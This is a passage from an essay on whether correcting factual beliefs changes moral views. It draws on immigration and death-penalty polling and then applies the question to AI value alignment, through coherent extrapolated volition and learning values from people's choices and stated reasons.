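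Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected beliefs about a more relevant fact, how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, but this still had little effect on attitudes. They found suggestive evidence that people instead changed how much welfare use they considered acceptable. For example, a man might think that half of immigrant families receive welfare and that anything above a third is too much. If he learned that the true figure was a fifth, he might lower his limit to a tenth. He would still conclude that immigrants use too much welfare, but researchers who measured only his factual belief would count the correction as a success.

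Other corrections have changed attitudes. An earlier version of the same study, *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024), names Haaland and Roth (2020) as a notable exception. They told Americans about research that found no harm to local workers from a large wave of immigration, and support for immigration rose. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, raised support by explaining how difficult it is to immigrate legally. Someone who thinks immigrants should "wait their turn" may reconsider on learning that most would-be immigrants have no queue to join.

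In Grigorieff et al., *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants*, participants received five statistics about immigrants, including how many were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Their attitudes to legal immigrants improved and were still detectably better a month later. Most of the improvement came from Republicans and others who started with more negative attitudes.

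Corrections therefore do have some effect, at least on attitudes to immigration. But the evidence suggests that people overestimate this effect, since a correction can change a belief a great deal while barely changing the attitude. In Grigorieff et al., the people with the most negative attitudes changed most, which is evidence against the idea that a correction works only after the opposing view has weakened. However, these people also had more room to change, and an attitude to immigrants is not always a moral conviction.

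### Capital punishment without deterrence

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts about it. Campaigners still say much the same. "The more you know about capital punishment, the less you like it," one says in Miller (2026), *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*. But Marshall made an exception for people who want retribution, and Clarke, Lambert and Whitt's *Executing the Innocent* reports that later studies tended to support this exception.

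For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 59% favoured the death penalty and 31% opposed it. Most knew little about how it worked in practice, and they said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. Given a list of reasons, people tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude did not come from reasoned beliefs, and might instead be an emotional expression of how people saw themselves politically.

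People can mispredict how they would respond to evidence, but later polls suggest that these predictions were roughly right. The table combines Gallup's results on deterrence, most of which PollingReport lists, with Gallup's results on support for the death penalty from *Attitudes Toward the Death Penalty for Persons Convicted of Murder* and Carroll (2004), *Americans and the Death Penalty*.

| Year | Favour the death penalty | Believe it deters murder |
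|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 72% to 75% | 62% |
| 1991 | 76% | 51% |
| 2004 | 68% | 35% |

Between 1985 and 1991, belief that the death penalty is a deterrent fell by 11 points, but support for it did not fall, and reached a record 80% in 1994. According to the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995), Ellsworth and her colleague Samuel Gross noticed that the two were moving in opposite directions, and that supporters now gave retribution as their reason far more often than any other. Swift reports in Gallup's *Americans: "Eye for an Eye" Top Reason for Death Penalty* that by 2014 only 7% of supporters mentioned deterrence, while 35% said "an eye for an eye" and 14% said that murderers deserve it.

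This is what the objection predicts. Many people gave up the factual belief and kept the moral view, which suggests that the view had another source all along. Some of them may always have wanted retribution and mentioned deterrence because it sounded more respectable. (Strictly speaking, the change in belief was not a correction. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies cannot show whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on the murder rate.)

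But the same history is a problem for the objection's first premise. If moral views strongly shaped beliefs about deterrence, supporters of the death penalty should have found a way to keep believing in it. Liu and colleagues reported that few people in their surveys held mixed views. But in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, Oliphant and Cerda (2026) found that only half of supporters think the death penalty deters serious crime. About a third of American adults favour it without believing in deterrence. Supporters are still much more likely than opponents to believe in deterrence (50% compared with 17%), so moral views and factual beliefs do match, but far from completely.

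### The effect of exonerations

Evidence of wrongful convictions is relevant even to people who believe that every murderer deserves to die, because retribution requires the condemned person to be guilty, whether or not executions deter crime. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* (2025) reports that in December 2003, 69% of Americans supported capital punishment, but only 37% would still have supported it if they believed that "quite a substantial number" of innocent people were convicted of murder.

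Answers to a hypothetical question may exaggerate the effect. In Oliphant and Cerda's survey, 73% of Americans said there was some risk of executing an innocent person, and only 32% of death penalty supporters thought the safeguards were adequate. So most supporters appear to accept that innocent people might die and favour the death penalty anyway. They may think wrongful executions are very rare, or they may have raised the number they will tolerate, as Rovelo and colleagues suspect people do with welfare.

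In *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun argue that newspapers' growing attention to wrongful convictions did much to reduce support for the death penalty. The reasons that opponents gave Gallup partly bear this out. Between 1991 and May 2003, opposition rose from 18% to 28% of Americans, and the share of opponents who mentioned wrongful convictions rose from 11% to 25%. Opponents who mentioned them therefore grew from about 2% to about 7% of all Americans. But the share of Americans who opposed the death penalty because it is wrong to take a life grew by about as much, from roughly 7% to 13%. People could give more than one reason, and the reasons they gave may not have been what changed their minds.

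The timing is also ambiguous. Governor George Ryan of Illinois halted executions in January 2000, after 13 people on the state's death row had been exonerated, and the decision made national news. But support for the death penalty had already fallen from 80% to 71% by 1999. Earlier exonerations may have contributed to that fall, but violent crime had also been declining since 1991, and people may have become less punitive because they were less afraid.

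### The young, the undecided and the public excuse

Defenders of the factual-correction claim can concede that committed adults rarely change their minds but argue that corrections could still influence people who have not formed a view. About 10% of Ellsworth and Ross's respondents were undecided, enough to swing a close referendum. Young people may matter even more over time. NewsNation's *Support for death penalty falls to lowest level in decades* quotes Gallup as noting that younger Americans first encountered the issue when many states were suspending or repealing the death penalty, often because of exonerations.

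Oliphant and Cerda's figures give this reply some support. Adults under 30 are the age group least likely to favour the death penalty (59%) and most likely to say that it puts innocent people at risk (78%). But they are also the most likely to believe that it deters crime (46%, compared with 37% of older groups). So if corrections turned young people against the death penalty, those corrections were probably about the risk to innocent people.

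The decline also reflects adults changing their minds, not only new generations replacing old ones. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that 46% of people aged 35 to 54 favoured the death penalty in Gallup's 2025 poll. These people were 21 to 40 in 2011, when Gallup found support of 52% among those aged 18 to 29 and 62% among those aged 30 to 49. Unless the samples were unrepresentative, support in this group must have fallen by at least several points during adulthood.

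A correction might also work by taking away an excuse. Politicians who can no longer claim that executions save lives have to defend killing people for retribution alone, and some may be unwilling to do so in public. Public corrections can affect what politicians say. In a 2015 field experiment, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that state legislators were less likely to have their accuracy questioned after receiving letters about the damage that fact-checkers could do to their reputations. Corrections could influence politicians in this way without any voter changing a moral view. But this depends on the politician having no other acceptable excuse, and American supporters of the death penalty could still cite retribution.

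Disproving the factual reason for a moral view may have more effect over several generations. Parents who condemn an act usually tell their children why, and children who learn that the reason is false may not come to condemn the act themselves. Masturbation could be an example. Christian writers condemned it long before eighteenth-century doctors blamed it for disease, so the moral belief probably contributed to the medical one. Doctors later abandoned the claim, and many people stopped condemning the practice. The Catholic Church, which had condemned it on other grounds, still does. The correction may therefore have changed the views of people who had come to rely on the medical claim, even though the condemnation did not originally depend on it.

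### Can a rationalisation be reasonable?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalisation in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). It resembles the influence of moral judgments on factual beliefs, which has so far looked like a source of error. People ordinarily decide what to do based on what they believe and want. When they rationalise, they act first, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and finally adopt them as their own.

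Cushman thinks that inventing reasons for what we already do can be useful because people's behaviour depends on instincts, habits and social norms as well as on reasoning. Evolution, trial and error, and the experience of earlier generations have shaped these influences, so they may contain information that people have never put into words. In parts of South America, for example, people remove the poison from bitter cassava through a long series of steps, and many cannot explain what each step is for. A cook who follows the steps and concludes that unprepared cassava must be dangerous has invented a reason for an inherited habit. The reason is true, and the cook can now use it to decide what to feed a visitor.

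Moral disapproval could carry information about consequences in the same way. Suppose half of all unfamiliar practices are harmful, and a community condemns 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Someone who knows only that the community condemns a practice should think it 75% likely to be harmful, so on these assumptions inferring harm from condemnation is good reasoning.

Inferring harm from a community's condemnation is only as reliable as the process that produced the condemnation. If the community condemned harmful and harmless practices equally often, its disapproval would provide no information about harm. Norms are also more likely to reflect consequences that people can observe. Someone who eats badly prepared cassava falls ill, but nobody can observe a murder that the threat of execution prevented, so experience has had little chance to shape intuitions about whether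 executions deter murder. Slaveholders' intuitions about slavery may well have contained information, but probably about what served their own interests.

Cushman's argument also doesn't justify holding on to a rationalised belief against good evidence. Suppose a study is nine times as likely to find no harm if a practice is harmless as it is if the practice is harmful. If the study finds no harm, the 75% probability of harm should fall to 25%. Someone who inferred the harm from their disapproval also cannot treat that harm as a further reason to disapprove, because that would count the same evidence twice.

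If Cushman is right, the objection's second premise needs a qualification. An intuition that doesn't depend on a person's stated beliefs may still depend, through its history, on the consequences of the act. Discovering that the act is harmless would then give the person a reason to distrust the intuition, though the intuition might not weaken. Many of the students who condemned Julie and Mark still did so after the interviewer told them to assume that nobody had been harmed.

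### Which came first

Researchers could look for three kinds of evidence to decide whether a change in factual beliefs led to a moral change or followed it. Knowing that both changed in the same decade is not enough.

| Evidence | If the fact led the change | If the fact followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of the same people | People accept the fact before they soften their verdict | People soften their verdict before they accept the fact |
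| Who accepts the fact early | Whoever happens to encounter it, including people with firm views | Mainly people who were already wavering |
| When the evidence became available | Moral views change soon after people hear of it | People ignore it for years, until their moral views change |

The surveys would have to be frequent. If researchers questioned people only every five years, a woman who accepted a fact in March and changed her moral view in April would seem to have done both at once. People may also accept a fact years before they act on it, so order alone does not establish cause.

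The share of Americans who believed the death penalty is a deterrent fell from 62% in 1985 to 34% in 2006, and was 32% in 2011. In 2006, 71% of Americans told Gallup that the death penalty was morally acceptable. That figure had fallen to 52% by June 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). Most of the change in the factual belief therefore came before most of the change in the moral view, so the later moral change can't fully explain the growing doubts about deterrence. Those doubts may also be unrelated to the moral change.

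How much support for the death penalty has fallen recently is uncertain. Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* that 49% supported it in Gallup's latest poll, the first result below half since 1971. Oliphant and Cerda, most of whose respondents answered online, found 66% support a few months earlier, up six points since 2021. People are more willing to express support online than to a telephone interviewer, by 9 to 13 points in earlier comparisons. This explains much of the gap between the two polls, but not their different recent trends. Gallup also conducted its poll after Tennessee's failed execution of Christa Pike, which may have changed how people felt about executions without changing any belief about deterrence or innocence.

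DNA testing offers a better way to separate cause from effect, because public opinion cannot alter a test's result. Opponents of the death penalty often press for these tests, so states that carry out many of them may already be turning against the death penalty. But once a state has agreed to a test, the result can go either way. Virginia executed Roger Coleman in 1992 for a murder he denied to the end, and in 2006 a DNA test confirmed his guilt. Researchers could compare states where a widely reported test cleared a prisoner with states where one confirmed guilt. If support for the death penalty fell only where the test had cleared someone, the evidence of innocence would have led to the change.

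## Extrapolated values and the condition "if we knew more"

A DNA test can show that a prisoner was guilty, but voters may not believe the result, and those who do may not change their minds about executions. One proposal for AI would instead correct the false beliefs in a model of a person's mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI far more intelligent than people should act on what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better, rather than simply on what they ask for now.

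The proposal looks simplest if facts and values are separate, because the AI can then remove a false belief, keep the value and see what the person wants. But when someone holds a false belief because of a moral view, it is less clear what they would want if they knew more.

### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions.

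Yudkowsky lists four such conditions. First, people would know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was. Second, they would think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Third, people would be more like the people they wish they were, so desires they would rather not have would count for less. Fourth, they would have "grown up farther together", because people's values develop partly through living with others.

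The AI would act only where the results cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky wanted to count the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Two days after writing these rules, he decided that they belonged to a later stage, because the first extrapolation should mainly determine what kind of AI, if any, people want. In an example from Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a runaway AI to destroy them, but they might not agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect them and let them choose their own toppings. The restatement also warns that the scheme is too difficult for anyone's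 first attempt at such an AI.

Yudkowsky expects people's wishes to move closer together as they learn more, because some disagreements come from different guesses about the facts. His view is close to the factual-correction claim, applied to all of humanity.

### Fully informed selves

Philosophers with full-information accounts had already defined a person's good in a similar way, as what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible.

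Richard Brandt (1979) thought that a desire is rational if it would survive vivid, value-free reflection on the facts, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Peter Railton (1986) asked what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning. The informed self and the actual self have different needs, so what the informed self wants for itself may not suit the actual self. In an example from the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, someone going to a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows.

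David Sobel defends the use of informed desires in his 2009 article, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he argued that full-information accounts were unworkable. He thought that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgment of another. To avoid this, an adviser could live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the memories might be a poor guide to what each life was like, or drive the adviser mad. Informed selves at different times might also disagree, and an adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

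Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's objections about the adviser's character. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless person hurts their friends, but a person who lacks empathy may not care what such an adviser wants. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one might also have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that an account could require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related objection from Rosati by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their existing motivations.

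These objections are weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, because an AI needs only a good estimate of what people want, whereas a philosophical definition has to be right in every case. *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, similarly replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes.

The philosopher David Enoch raises a more basic question: if a person's desires are what make things good for them, why correct those desires at all? People replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, the watch could never be wrong. Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing, just as clearing the palate between ice creams helps them tell which flavour they like.

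That is a good reason to want people to have true beliefs about their options. But it does not cover someone who would see the evidence and reject it. A philosopher can stipulate that the informed self believes the facts, while an AI has to decide how its model of the person comes to believe them.

### Three ways of knowing more

An AI could replace a person's false beliefs with true ones, hold everything else fixed and ask what the person would then want. It could instead simulate how the person would respond to learning the facts, given their present habits of reasoning. Or it could also correct the person's reasoning, so that wanting a particular conclusion no longer affected how they weighed the evidence.

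Replacement, teaching and repair all have some support in the writings on extrapolation. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes replacement. The AI separates someone's ultimate values from their beliefs about the world, substitutes its own beliefs and runs the decision again. A man about to drink bleach that he thinks is water would then choose water. Yudkowsky's 2004 text combines replacement with something closer to teaching. He imagines inserting new knowledge into a mind, letting the person think for a year and seeing what they conclude. Railton's informed self, which makes no errors in reasoning, implies repair.

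All three should give the same answer for Fred's boxes and the glass of bleach, because nobody has a moral stake in where a diamond is. They can give different answers when a moral view has shaped the factual belief.

Suppose Irene thinks paid surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else, should be illegal. She says it harms the children. Suppose also that it doesn't, and that she came to believe it does largely because the practice already made her uneasy.

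If the AI replaces her belief, she may drop her objection, because it had come to rest mainly on the supposed damage. If the objection still rests on her unease, she will keep it but have no reason to give, like many of the students who condemned Julie and Mark. It is also unclear what holding everything else fixed would mean. Irene may remember a neighbour's surrogate-born son as troubled and think that researchers who find no damage are naive. The AI must either leave these beliefs in conflict with the one it has inserted or decide how many of her other beliefs to change.

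If the AI teaches Irene, she reads the studies and notices that many of them rely on parents, who have reason to say that their children are happy. She may disbelieve the results. Or she may accept them and decide that surrogacy is wrong because it exploits poor women. If the AI shows her that this is false too, she may find another reason. Since people may resist contrary evidence until they have seen a lot of it, Irene could still oppose surrogacy after ten studies but support it after fifty, so the AI would have to decide how many to show her.

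If the AI repairs her reasoning, she accepts the studies and believes that surrogacy exploits women only to the extent that the evidence supports it. She still feels uneasy, and the AI has to decide whether the unease is another distortion or one of her values. If it removes the unease, she has no objection left. If it treats the unease as a conviction that nobody should sell a pregnancy, she still objects, but without the false belief.

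These differences could determine whether people's wishes cohere. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 600 oppose paid surrogacy and say that it damages children. Of these, 200 really do object for that reason, and the other 400 object because surrogacy makes them uneasy. Suppose the AI taught them all the facts. Half of the 200 would drop their objection, and the other half would disbelieve the evidence or find another reason to object. The 400 would keep objecting.

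| What the AI does | Opponents remaining |
|---|---|
| Replaces the false belief | 400 |
| Teaches people the facts | 500 |
| Repairs their reasoning and treats unease as a value | 400 |
| Repairs their reasoning and treats unease as a distortion | 0 |

The AI would find the population evenly split if it taught people, but would find no opposition at all if it removed their unease.

### Choosing a procedure

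The AI could not decide which procedure to use just by learning more about surrogacy. Knowing more about Irene would help, such as where her unease came from and whether she would disbelieve the studies, but the choice is also partly moral. Someone who cares most about people's right to make up their own minds has a reason to prefer teaching, even if it leaves Irene mistaken, while someone who cares more about the childless couples affected by her views has a reason to prefer repair.

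Yudkowsky's answer is to include only the desires that people would want the AI to include. But the AI has to ask some version of Irene which desires those are. The present Irene may be satisfied with how she weighs evidence, as most of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants were. An Irene whose way of weighing evidence had been corrected might be grateful for the change, but the AI would have had to make it before asking her.

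Yudkowsky recognised a general version of this problem. The AI can't start from what people would count as wisdom if they were wiser, because it doesn't yet have a definition of "wiser". He suggests starting with what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. This works only if "knew more" has a clear meaning, but in Irene's case it could mean at least three things.

Arbital acknowledges that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden. Its companion page, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds, and warns that a superintelligent AI might find a spinning pattern of pixels that changed someone's mind by hacking their brain. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about experience in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking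 it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any.

So someone has to judge which changes of mind are improvements. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that our hypothetical selves have authority over what we value only if we choose to give it to them. If he is right, Irene could learn what all her extrapolated selves think of surrogacy and still have to decide which of them to listen to.

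### Can the other conditions remove the bias?

Defenders of the proposal can reply that Yudkowsky never meant "knew more" to be the only condition. In his example of rationalisation, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the AI leaves the killing out of his volition. Arbital describes a person who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness. A printout of their own emotions would show them a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind.

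Self-knowledge and the wish to be a better person can therefore remove some biases that new facts would not. They help Fred because he disapproves of his own hatred, but Irene might examine her unease and decide that she was right to feel it.

The order in which the AI applies the conditions could also matter. Irene might read the studies fairly if she reflected on her unease beforehand, but if she read them first, she might think of so many new objections that her unease came to seem wise. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order if the first produced no coherent answer, and have a person he calls the Last Judge check the result. He insists that the AI must not force people's wishes to agree. But trying another order only when people disagree still favours procedures that remove disagreement. In the surrogacy example, the AI removes the most disagreement by treating unease as a distortion.

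### Treating disagreement as uncertainty

An AI could instead run all three procedures and treat any disagreement between them as uncertainty about what Irene wants. Yudkowsky uses the term "spread" for cases where the AI can't predict someone's volition, and he wants the AI to leave people's options open when the spread is large. This AI would keep people from drinking bleach, since the procedures agree about that, but it would neither ban nor promote surrogacy.

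This caution would prevent many mistakes, but leaving the law as it is does not treat everyone equally. Where surrogacy is legal, Irene has to tolerate something she thinks is wrong, and where it is illegal, some couples have to remain childless.

If the AI can't avoid a decision, it could hold a vote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested handling uncertainty between ethical theories with an imaginary parliament, in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which crazy88 co-wrote, applies the idea to a single person. The AI simulates versions of the person that have developed differently, and these versions vote and trade. This avoids three of Sobel's four objections, though perhaps not the worry about an adviser who thinks the person would be better off dead. The parliament could also include the Irenes that different procedures produce,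 but somebody would have to decide how many seats each one gets. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final solution to conflicts between people.

The bargaining rules also matter. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in Bostrom's original version, where a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, which the others rate at −100, while the other 99% agree on a future that they rate at +1. If bargaining fails, the majority's expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. A future they rate at 0 would be slightly better for them, so the 1% could demand control of everything. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the random-dictator rule.

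### Objections that survive correction

Another reply is that Irene's remaining objection may reveal what she values. Perhaps she never cared much about research on surrogate-born children, and "it damages the children" was a respectable way of saying that pregnancy should not be for sale. If so, correcting her false belief was useful even though her verdict stayed the same, because it showed her real reason for it. An AI that treated her unease as a bias and removed it would also remove the value it was trying to find.

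But prejudices can survive correction too. The AI could try to tell whether Irene's unease is a prejudice by checking what causes it. If she doesn't mind a woman carrying her sister's child without pay, her objection is probably about money. If she minds only when the future parents are two men, it may be more like the bitterness about green shoes, and she might disown it once she noticed. If she noticed and didn't disown it, the AI would again have to decide whether to count it.

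*Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise. Such a theory might show whether Irene should develop her unease or outgrow it. Even a model that accurately predicted every remark she would make about surrogacy might not show this.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that AIs do more of the moral thinking themselves. Once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, they would make most high-stakes decisions, considering moral arguments and sometimes changing their priorities as a result. Such an AI might not need to work out what Irene would think after fifty studies. But its testers would still have to judge whether its changes of mind were good ones. And if the AI had learned its starting values from people like Irene, it might have learned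 their factual mistakes as well.

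## Learning people's values from the reasons they state

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. Irene, who opposes paid surrogacy and says it harms the children, would be a difficult case. Her opposition depends both on what she cares about and on what she thinks surrogacy does. She might care moderately about the harm and think it very likely, or care enormously and think it fairly rare. To infer either her values or her beliefs from her opposition, the system has to measure or assume the other.

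### The closed noodle shop

Engineers often avoid this problem by assuming that people know the facts and, apart from random mistakes, choose what they like best. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman dropped that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) and wrote a program that infers values, false beliefs and biases together.

In one of their examples, a man takes a roundabout route through a small grid of streets and eats at a vegetarian cafe. He may have gone the long way to avoid walking past a tempting donut shop, or he may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program starts with many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they think are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how often they choose at random. It calculates how likely each would be to take this route, then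 uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them the man probably is.

To learn how much he likes noodles, the program has to consider what he believes. His route suggests that he likes noodles if he thinks the noodle shop is open, but the program can't infer anything about his taste for them from the route if he knows the shop is closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest.

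The program can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. When a person ate at the donut shop twice and the cafe once, it gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed.

Before it has data on a person's choices, however, the program treats tastes and beliefs as independent, so it assumes that loving noodles doesn't make someone more likely to think the noodle shop is open. That is reasonable for restaurants but would be a mistake with Irene, whose unease about surrogacy helped convince her that it harms children.

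### Opposite values and the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example in which opposite values lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She matches his bet, and they compare hands. If she wants the money and trusts the odds, this is the right decision, because she will probably win. It is also the right decision if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence to mean that he has the better hand.

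More evidence about Alice might settle the question, for example how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, even complete evidence about behaviour is not enough. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs and biases. Even a learner who knows what someone would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly that behaviour.

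For example, the learner could explain a lifelong vegetarian in any of these ways:

- She values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She values nothing, and avoids meat for no reason.
- She wants to eat meat, and always chooses the option she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. All three explanations of the vegetarian are about as short as an explanation can be, because each consists of her behaviour plus a brief instruction. Any sensible explanation also has an equally simple counterpart that reverses both the values and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer because they have to describe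 people's many biases in detail.

A learner therefore needs normative assumptions, about what values people are likely to have and what behaviour is reasonable. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The program that explained the trip to the cafe worked because its designers had built some of them in.

Learning from people's explanations still requires assumptions, because talking is also behaviour. When Irene says she opposes surrogacy because it harms children, the learner has to assume that she is sincere and that she knows why she opposes it. The first assumption is usually safe, but the second is doubtful if people sometimes reach a moral verdict first and find the harm afterwards.

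### What a stated reason can leave out

Suppose Irene rates surrogacy from −5 (very wrong) to 5 (very good), and her verdict v follows a simple formula:

v = d − w·p

Here p is her estimate of the chance that surrogacy harms a child, w is the weight she gives to that harm, and d is any objection she has that doesn't depend on harm. A stronger objection makes d more negative. She rates surrogacy −3 and puts the chance of harm at 0.6, which gives the learner one equation with two unknowns, w and d.

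Irene says she objects because of the harm. A learner that takes this as her complete reason sets d to 0. Then −3 = −0.6w, so w is 5. If good research puts the chance of harm at only 0.1, the learner predicts that her verdict will rise to −0.5, close to indifference, once she knows this.

But suppose d is really −2.4 and w is 1. Her verdict is still −2.4 − 0.6 = −3, so this explanation fits everything she has told the learner equally well. After the correction, her verdict will be −2.4 − 0.1 = −2.5. The learner expected the correction to remove five sixths of her opposition, but it removes only one sixth. Irene hasn't lied, because the harm really was one of her reasons.

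The learner has a further problem if p depends on d. Suppose that

p = e − k·d

where e is the chance of harm that Irene would see if she had no other objection, and k is how much each point of objection adds to it. If e is 0.12 and k is 0.2, she arrives at 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6. Research that lowers e to 0.1 but leaves this influence in place will lower p only to 0.58, and her verdict will barely move, from −3 to −2.98. It will reach −2.5 only if she fully accepts the figure of 0.1.

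As with surveys about the death penalty, collecting data from more people doesn't solve the problem. The table shows three people with the same e, k and w as Irene, so they differ only in how much they object to surrogacy for reasons other than harm.

| Person | Other objection (d) | Believed chance of harm (p) | Verdict (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Lena | −1.2 | 0.36 | −1.56 |
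| Irene | −2.4 | 0.60 | −3.00 |

A learner given only the last two columns will fit them perfectly with the line v = 0.6 − 6p. It will infer that these people give harm a weight of 6, when the true weight is 1, and predict that Irene would be neutral if she put the chance of harm at 0.1. This prediction is worse than the one based on Irene alone.

### Robots that learn from reasons

Engineers have begun to train systems on people's reasons as well as their choices, usually to solve a different problem. Suppose a person watches two recordings of a robot arm and prefers the one where it picks up a large red cube to the one where it picks up a small blue cube. The choice doesn't show whether the person cares about size or colour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short written reason to the preference, such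 as "the cube is larger".

The ReCouPLe method represents each recording and each reason as a list of numbers. It splits each recording's numbers into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the system to explain the person's choice by the matching part. In the strict version, the remainders of both recordings should receive equal scores, much like setting d to 0. A looser version lets those scores differ but trains the system to attribute more of the preference to the stated reason. Even the looser version would probably go wrong with Irene, because harm accounts for only 0.6 of her 3 points of opposition.

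Hwang and colleagues tested the method by training systems on scenes where the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, then swapping the colours. With camera images and training on two tasks, a system that was given no reasons ranked 17% of pairs correctly on the task of picking up the larger cube, while the strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 71% correctly. After training on four tasks, the figures were 53% and 96%. In a version without camera images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%.

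The swap tests whether the system has learned to use the reason, but not whether the reason is true, because a computer generated the preferences and always gave the real reason. In other experiments, the computer picked one of several reasons that had contributed to a preference, so the stated reason was true but incomplete. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reasons are reliable. A harder test would train the system on choices that depended on colour, with "the cube is larger" as the stated reason, and check whether it detected the mismatch.

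*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a robot learns which movements people prefer and which labels, such as safety or smoothness, explain the preference. The added labels helped the robot balance efficiency against what people wanted. But a system can learn to predict the reasons people give even if those reasons didn't affect their choices.

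### Interviews and maps of values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a chatbot interviewed people about what mattered to them in particular situations and summarised each value on a card. GPT-4 then wrote stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. The votes of a representative sample of Americans produced a largely consistent ranking of values. This method tests whether people endorse a value on reflection, but not whether the value on Irene's card, perhaps "protecting children", is what makes her oppose surrogacy.

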